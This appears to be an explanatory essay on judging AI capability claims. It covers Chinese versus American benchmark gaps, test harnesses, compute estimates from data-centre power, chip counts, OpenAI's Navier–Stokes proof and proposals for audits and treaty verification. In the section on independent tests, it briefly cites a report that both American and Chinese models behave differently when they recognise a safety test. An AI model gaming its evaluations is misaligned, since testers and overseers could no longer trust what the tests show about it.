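Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. The company said K3's overall performance still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its table of 35 benchmarks could easily give a stronger impression. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 benchmarks tested cybersecurity, and 24 tested either vision or *agentic* work, in which a model uses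 tools to complete a task in many steps.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testers, then examined that subject in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a benchmark of 41 real faults in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is an attack that lets the attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved this on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and K3 on none.

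K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

These results show that K3 was well behind in cybersecurity, but not that it was equally far behind elsewhere or that Moonshot's other scores were inflated. The testers called their work preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

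Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on popular benchmarks because of the model's "brittleness". Clark co-founded Anthropic, a Moonshot competitor, so his suspicion needs the same checking as Moonshot's claims. A better test would be to run K3 on new tasks that closely resemble the published ones. If it did much worse on the new tasks than rival models with similar published scores, tuning would be a likely explanation.

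### How many months behind?

Several other groups have estimated how far Chinese or open-weight models lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) is the British government's estimate for cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimates the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

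| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five subjects | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, four subjects | 6 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
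| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–2.9 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with American models, Epoch's index | 4.4–6.1 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Some of these estimates agree better than they seem to. Epoch's seven-month average for China covers individual gaps of four to 14 months, a range that includes nearly every other figure in the table. On cybersecurity, the British and American testers both found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The testers are allies who sometimes run tests together, so their results aren't fully independent, but they used different tasks. UK AISI's upper figure of seven months comes from its simulated network attacks, which it considers weaker evidence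 because it has fewer of them.

Other differences are real. Open models lag about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. This could be because developers tuned their models to public tests, but private benchmarks may also contain harder or more practical tasks. Switching from one index to another increases Kimi K3's lag by a factor of about two or more. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at these.

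All these lag figures measure how long ago the leading models were as good as the weaker one is now, not how long the weaker side will take to reach the leaders' present level. That catch-up time can be much longer than the lag if the leaders have just made a big advance. For example, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release, although K3 was only about five months behind on the usual measure.

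Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites 2.7%, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%. Such percentages may mean very little, because they depend on where the scale begins. V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every model's score, V4 Pro would be only 4% below GPT-5.5, although its chance of solving any task would be the same.

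Rankings can mislead too. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because its American rivals had released new models, not because it had become worse.

More recent comparisons suggest that the American lead has grown again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the best Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added ones, so changes in scores since July could reflect the new tests as well as progress. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

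Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up. A steady lag of six months may feel like catching up, because every few months a Chinese company matches a model that recently seemed extraordinary.

### How the testers ran the model

A model's score also depends on the *harness*, which is the software, tools and budget testers use to run it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

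Both scores are genuine, but only the 62.7% is comparable with other companies' results, because the foundation tests all the models with the standard harness. The 99.9% is a better guide to what customers can achieve with OpenAI's features. Comparing it with a rival's standard score would exaggerate Astra's lead.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a score depends on the model and also on the benchmark version, the instructions, the computing budget, the marking method and the date. He gives an example from METR, an organisation that estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR updated its tasks, and Costa compared seven models measured on both versions. If one model's horizon was four times another's on the old version, it would typically be about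 5.3 times as long on the new one. Joining the old figures to the new ones would therefore show a jump in progress that came partly from the change of tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three time horizons in June 2026 instead of one, and cautioned that they were not robust.

Small details of how a test is run can change the result. CAISI used Z.ai's own recommended instructions when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without them. A tester who left them out could easily have accused the company of exaggerating. CAISI also switched off some of the safety filters on American models, because a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task. This is reasonable for comparing abilities, but the public can't use those versions, so Chinese models may be less far behind the American models that ordinary users can get.

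A laboratory's reported score can differ from an independent result because the two tests used different versions of a model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, probably with more computing power, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. Dividing OpenAI's score by Epoch's gives an inflation factor of about 2.5, but this wouldn't measure dishonesty because the tests differed.

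The other dispute involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The website LMArena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta submitted an experimental version optimised for conversation, which came second. The released version ranked around 30th. But the GPQA score Meta reported for Maverick was within 3 points of the score Epoch measured, so an analyst who judged Meta's honesty from GPQA alone would have expected its LMArena ranking to be reliable too.

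Poor testing can also make a model look weaker than it is. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines the tests that companies run to find out whether their models are dangerous. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. On some of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100% by running the model better.

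A model that solves a task 15% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 80% of the time. The 80% figure is relevant if the user can easily tell which attempt worked, as a hacker can, and the 15% figure is relevant if the first mistake does lasting damage.

Companies have less reason to seek the highest possible score on tests for dangerous capabilities, because a dangerous model may need expensive safeguards. A company might therefore overstate a model's abilities in its advertising and understate them in its safety report. Either can happen unintentionally. For example, staff who are content with a low score may stop trying to raise it.

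Independent tests can also be misleading. UK AISI says that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports in both American and Chinese models.

### What a good score shows

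A company can report accurate, fairly selected scores and still draw too broad a conclusion from them. Stanford HAI's main example of this is the use of GPQA scores to support claims about reasoning. A model might answer GPQA's multiple-choice questions by reasoning, by remembering similar material, or by eliminating unlikely options. To show that the model reasons well, the company would need evidence from other kinds of task, such as problems with no listed answers in fields where the model has seen little similar material.

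Baack and colleagues found that companies attribute different abilities to the same benchmark, depending on the story they want to tell. A reader can look at a few of the tasks to see what a benchmark measures, instead of relying on the company's label. For example, the researchers found that tests labeled as general knowledge and reasoning mostly cover science, engineering and especially mathematics.

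In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. The simulation has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the target. The testers therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks when someone directs it to and has already given it access. A public announcement could exaggerate the same result as "K3 can break into a company's network on its own".

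## Estimating unreleased AI systems and computing power

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, but they can study the resources used to train it. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small city uses, and the buildings that house the chips are so large that they are hard to hide. Occasionally a company also publishes something the model has produced, such as a mathematical proof, which outsiders can check without access to the model.

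### From cooling fans to computing power

A model's *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers usually estimate how much compute a data centre can supply by starting with its electrical power.

Epoch AI estimates the electrical power of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment is a good guide to power. Much of this equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts count the fans, measure their diameter and calculate how much heat they could remove. They can't see how fast the fans turn, so an estimate from fans alone may be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. Permits for generators and power lines provide a separate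 estimate.

A permit shows what a company is allowed to run, which can differ from what it is running. In spring 2025 the mayor of Memphis said only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in the city were on. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, photographed the site from the air with a thermal camera and found 33 giving off heat.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a site has 100 megawatts (MW) of power, and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The site can then run about 71,000 chips. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieves only 35% of that in training because it spends much of its time waiting for data. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site can supply:

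71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the company says it used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model there in 90 days, it would have needed about five times more compute than this. The analyst can check how much the answer depends on each assumption:

| Assumption | Main value | Alternative | Resulting compute (10²⁶ FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power of the site | 100 MW | 50–200 MW | 1.0–3.9 |
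| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2–1.2 kW | 1.4–2.3 |
| Share of top speed achieved | 35% | 20–50% | 1.1–2.8 |
| Length of training | 90 days | 60–180 days | 1.3–3.9 |
| Type of chip | 10¹⁵ a second at 1.4 kW | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ a second at 2 kW | 3.4 |

None of these changes alone would make the claim true. But if the site had 200 MW of the newer chips, running at 50% of their top speed, it could supply about 9.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and the claim would be nearly right. The analyst would have to be wrong about three things in the same direction, so the claim is unlikely but not impossible.

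The calculation also assumes that the company trained the model at one site. If it linked several data centres, the analyst has to add up their computing power. The result is an upper limit on the compute used for training, since the company may be using most of its chips to serve customers. Treating that limit as the amount used would repeat the mistake of analysts who estimated the number of Soviet missiles from factory capacity.

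### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. Many people found this hard to believe because American companies were spending billions on AI.

Outsiders could check part of the claim with arithmetic. Training takes about six operations for each *parameter* (an adjustable number in the model) that the model uses on each *token* (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek said V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also said that this main stage of training took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. Each chip must therefore have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 35% of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, or 17% for the faster 8-bit arithmetic that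 DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both percentages are believable, whereas a result of 120% would have meant that at least one of DeepSeek's figures was false.

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At rents between $1.50 and $3, the cost would be between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. DeepSeek says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. If the final training run used, for example, a fifth of all the chip time that went into developing V3, the full computing cost at $2 an hour would be about $28 million.

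The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is almost 290 times DeepSeek's figure, but the two are compatible because DeepSeek's figure covers only the rent for a single training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the price of all the company's equipment. Outsiders can't check the estimate of 50,000 chips.

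Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fairer comparison in January 2025, when he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He argued that DeepSeek's cost was roughly in line with how fast training costs were falling. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for controls on chip exports to China, so he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But if his figure is right, the gap between the two companies was much less than a hundredfold.

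### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Private analysts' estimates ran as high as about 800,000. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, not counting Huawei's other AI chips.

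Some of the disagreement may come from what people count. Each 910C chip contains two large pieces of silicon called dies, so counting dies gives twice the total of counting finished chips. An estimate of what Chinese factories can make would also leave out Huawei's stockpile of foreign-made dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei despite American export rules.

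Counting dies alone can overestimate the number of finished chips, because chips also need memory and some are lost during assembly. Suppose Huawei has a million dies, puts two in each chip, and loses a quarter of the chips during assembly. It could finish 375,000 chips, but if it can get high-speed memory for only 250,000, it can finish only 250,000. The embassy analysts who counted V-1 parts overestimated the number of finished flying bombs for the same reason.

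Several of the people making public statements had a motive for what they said, though not always the obvious one. A low figure made the export controls run by Kessler's department look effective. Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, often described Huawei as a formidable competitor. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told a Chinese state newspaper that the United States had exaggerated his company's achievements. He may have said this out of modesty or to avoid tighter controls.

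Physical evidence can settle part of the dispute. The Canadian firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's 910C chips in 2025 and found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. An estimate based only on Chinese factories would therefore have been too low for that year. It might be too high for later years if the stockpile of foreign parts ran out and Chinese factories couldn't replace them.

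### A proof that outsiders can check

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, which it called "significantly more capable" than its public model GPT-6 Astra, had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a *blowup*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

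Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had described its result to journalists on a call without publishing the proof, so outsiders at first had only the company's word. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had posted proofs about related equations that anyone could check by computer. Outsiders already had some reason to believe OpenAI, because mathematicians would soon have demanded the proof and a false claim would have been very embarrassing.

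OpenAI then published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument and reject it if a step is missing. This was a costly signal in the sense used earlier because, unlike a ministry parading wooden missiles, OpenAI could not have produced a valid proof of a hard theorem unless a person or machine had found one.

The Lean code ran as expected, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. If a definition accidentally allowed infinitely strong forces, for example, Lean could accept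 a proof of a much easier theorem.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta he was "thrilled". Others were less happy with the 166-page paper. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

### Which problem did OpenAI solve?

Proving any one of the four statements in Fefferman's description resolves the prize problem. Under statements A and B, a fluid that starts smooth always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. Under statements C and D, the equations, which may include a smooth outside force, can break down. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it proved both C and D.

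Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that the proof caused controversy among mathematicians because it uses an external force designed to produce the breakdown. Many mainly wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up without such a force. OpenAI had already addressed part of this objection by explaining that the force stays smooth and that the fluid's own motion produces the infinite speed. Its claim to have settled the official problem is accurate if the Lean theorem matches statement C, but a headline saying that fluids can blow up on their own would exaggerate the result.

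On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof of blowup with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. If the proof is correct, it also establishes statement C, because zero force is a smooth force.

There was even less independent evidence for the new proof in the days after its release. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the general strategy was clear but the paper needed more work. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depended on a numerical certificate that the two men had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had reported checking that the theorem stated in Lean matched the original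 problem.

### Where the ideas came from

Both teams built on years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. As Tao (2026) describes their method, they repeatedly add small, rapidly varying waves to a solution. The slower motion of the fluid amplifies each wave until it dominates, and then they add the next. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained blowups this way, but only with forces that were not smooth enough for the prize problem.

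Buckmaster told NPR he believed OpenAI had been tipped off about the approach he and Alpöge were using. The pair had also used OpenAI's tools in their research. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it did not access their user data. But it admits it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

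OpenAI's proof uses a method similar to theirs, according to *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026). This is only weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet. For the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, OpenAI says it proved a different result by quite different methods.

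The rumour was useful to OpenAI even if nobody passed on any mathematics. A company that hears a problem has just been solved learns that the problem is within reach, and so has a much better reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

### How much did the model do alone?

A proof is equally valid whoever wrote it, so checking it can't show how much help the model had. For that, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account, which describes a good deal of human guidance:

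- Staff chose the problems and gave different versions of them to different groups of agents, which were copies of the model working together.
- When one group solved a version of the Euler problem, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used another AI tool to collect the best ideas and pass them between groups.
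- Partway through, staff replaced the model with a further trained version.

The winning group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents ran for all 88 hours, each produced about 41 tokens a second, which is a normal speed for a large model. The figures are consistent, although this doesn't confirm them. NPR estimates that that many tokens would cost $6 million to $10 million at the prices of OpenAI's best public model.

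So the proof is strong evidence that the model can do very advanced mathematics with expert guidance and a lot of computing power, but much weaker evidence about what one copy would do if someone simply gave it a problem.

OpenAI also tried the other open Millennium problems, and announced a solution to only one. We can't calculate a fair success rate from this, because staff moved agents away from the rest. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports Tao's complaint that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches. He worried about losing ideas that might help mathematicians, but the failures would also help anyone trying to measure the model's ability. For a better test, outside mathematicians could choose several unpublished problems and a fixed computing budget, and the company could run the model without help and report every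 attempt.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, raises the same question about human help. He posted it on 20 November and says he found it with Claude, his employer's model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement and wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Independent mathematicians soon ran the 17 million lines of Lean code through several checking programs, and the results support the proof. But the account of who contributed what comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee.

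### Claims about automated research

AI companies also publish figures about their internal work that outsiders usually cannot check. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

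A percentage like this depends on how the company divides the work into tasks. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead 74 tasks that take ten hours each. Claude leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks take only about 3% of the total hours.

The ratings could be biased in Claude's favour, but a constant bias can't explain the increase. The February figure was below 1%, so the rating model must have wrongly credited Claude with less than about 1% of the tasks that people led that month. The bias could still have grown if Anthropic later used a different model for the ratings or began giving Claude tasks that are harder to classify. Reading the increase as real therefore assumes that the bias stayed roughly constant. Nove made the same assumption about Soviet managers, and outsiders could test it here only by rating a sample of the same tasks themselves.

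OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities under this definition, so the claim is narrower than the word "automated" suggests. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in.

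Some outside evidence points the other way. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and the companies' September claims involve newer models. Still, the two cases suggest that an agent can do most of the work on a project without producing research that experts accept. The percentage of tasks that AI leads would not reveal this.

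### Why companies may have more than they admit

Public evidence can also make a company's best model look weaker than it is. OpenAI says it began training its new internal model on 28 August and had the Navier–Stokes proof by 5 September. An analyst who judged the company by GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September would have underestimated what it could do. Tests of released models give a minimum estimate of a company's capabilities, which may be much greater.

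A company may keep quiet because rivals could learn from an announcement that something is possible, just as OpenAI learned from a rumour. It may also hold back a model that it considers dangerous or too expensive to offer to customers. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a Lean-verified result on the Euler equations by 22 August but were still improving the written version when word leaked.

A company may not know how much its own model can do. In the earlier examples, test scores rose several times over when researchers allowed more attempts or improved how they ran the model. Few testers would spend millions of dollars running 10,000 copies on one question, so an ordinary safety test could easily miss an ability that appears only at that scale.

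### What auditors could find

Outsiders could learn more if independent auditors had access to the laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check leading companies' claims about safety and security. That information could include training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. An auditor with the same access could also check a claim about automated research by examining a random sample of tasks.

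The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, about the best that current practice achieves, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. The second gives them more confidential information and covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth. An audit today might therefore confirm that a company reported a test correctly, but it couldn't establish that the company had no stronger model.

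Audits also go out of date. An audit of OpenAI that ended on 27 August, for example, would have missed the model that solved Navier–Stokes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want continuous monitoring as well as periodic reviews. Several contributors work for organisations that already test AI models and might gain from more auditing, though their warnings about the limits of audits don't obviously serve that interest.

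Governments that sign a treaty limiting AI would have a harder task, because another government might be helping to hide a project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips and a country could spread a large training run over many smaller buildings.

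| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips leaving a declared site | Chips that nobody declared |
| Operators account for how they use their chips | A large training run at a declared site | A run split between several sites |
| Secure hardware runs tests that both sides have agreed | A false claim about a test result | Abilities the tests don't measure |
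| Staff report violations or give interviews | Hidden sites, models or test results | Projects whose staff stay silent or don't know the purpose |

The second method subtracts the chip time an operator can account for from the total its site could supply. The invented 100 MW site has about 150 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% of the chips' top speed, such a run would take about 79 million chip-hours, so the operator has to prove how it used roughly half of the total. At 50%, the run would take only 56 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account for almost two-thirds. Inspectors also have to add up the unexplained time at different sites, because ten sites that each stayed just below the limit could together carry out a run almost ten times as large as the treaty allows.

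Tracking chips reveals a secret project only if the totals are very accurate. Suppose analysts estimate that a country has a million chips, give or take 10%, and inspectors locate 900,000, give or take 5%. About 100,000 appear to be missing, but if the two errors are independent, the true number could be from none to about 210,000. The 100 MW site needed only 71,000 chips, so this method could miss a site that size. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000, so the calculation would be almost useless for China unless its government let inspectors into the factories.

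Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of development, but they expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a government running its own advanced AI project should have a division to track its adversaries' progress. That division would probably value a well-placed source as highly as American intelligence valued Penkovsky, who said the missile gap was a hoax months before satellites confirmed it. It would also need a way to recognise a fabricator like Curveball, and chip counts and power estimates could help. For example, analysts would have good reason to doubt an informant who described a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a site with 20 MW of power.
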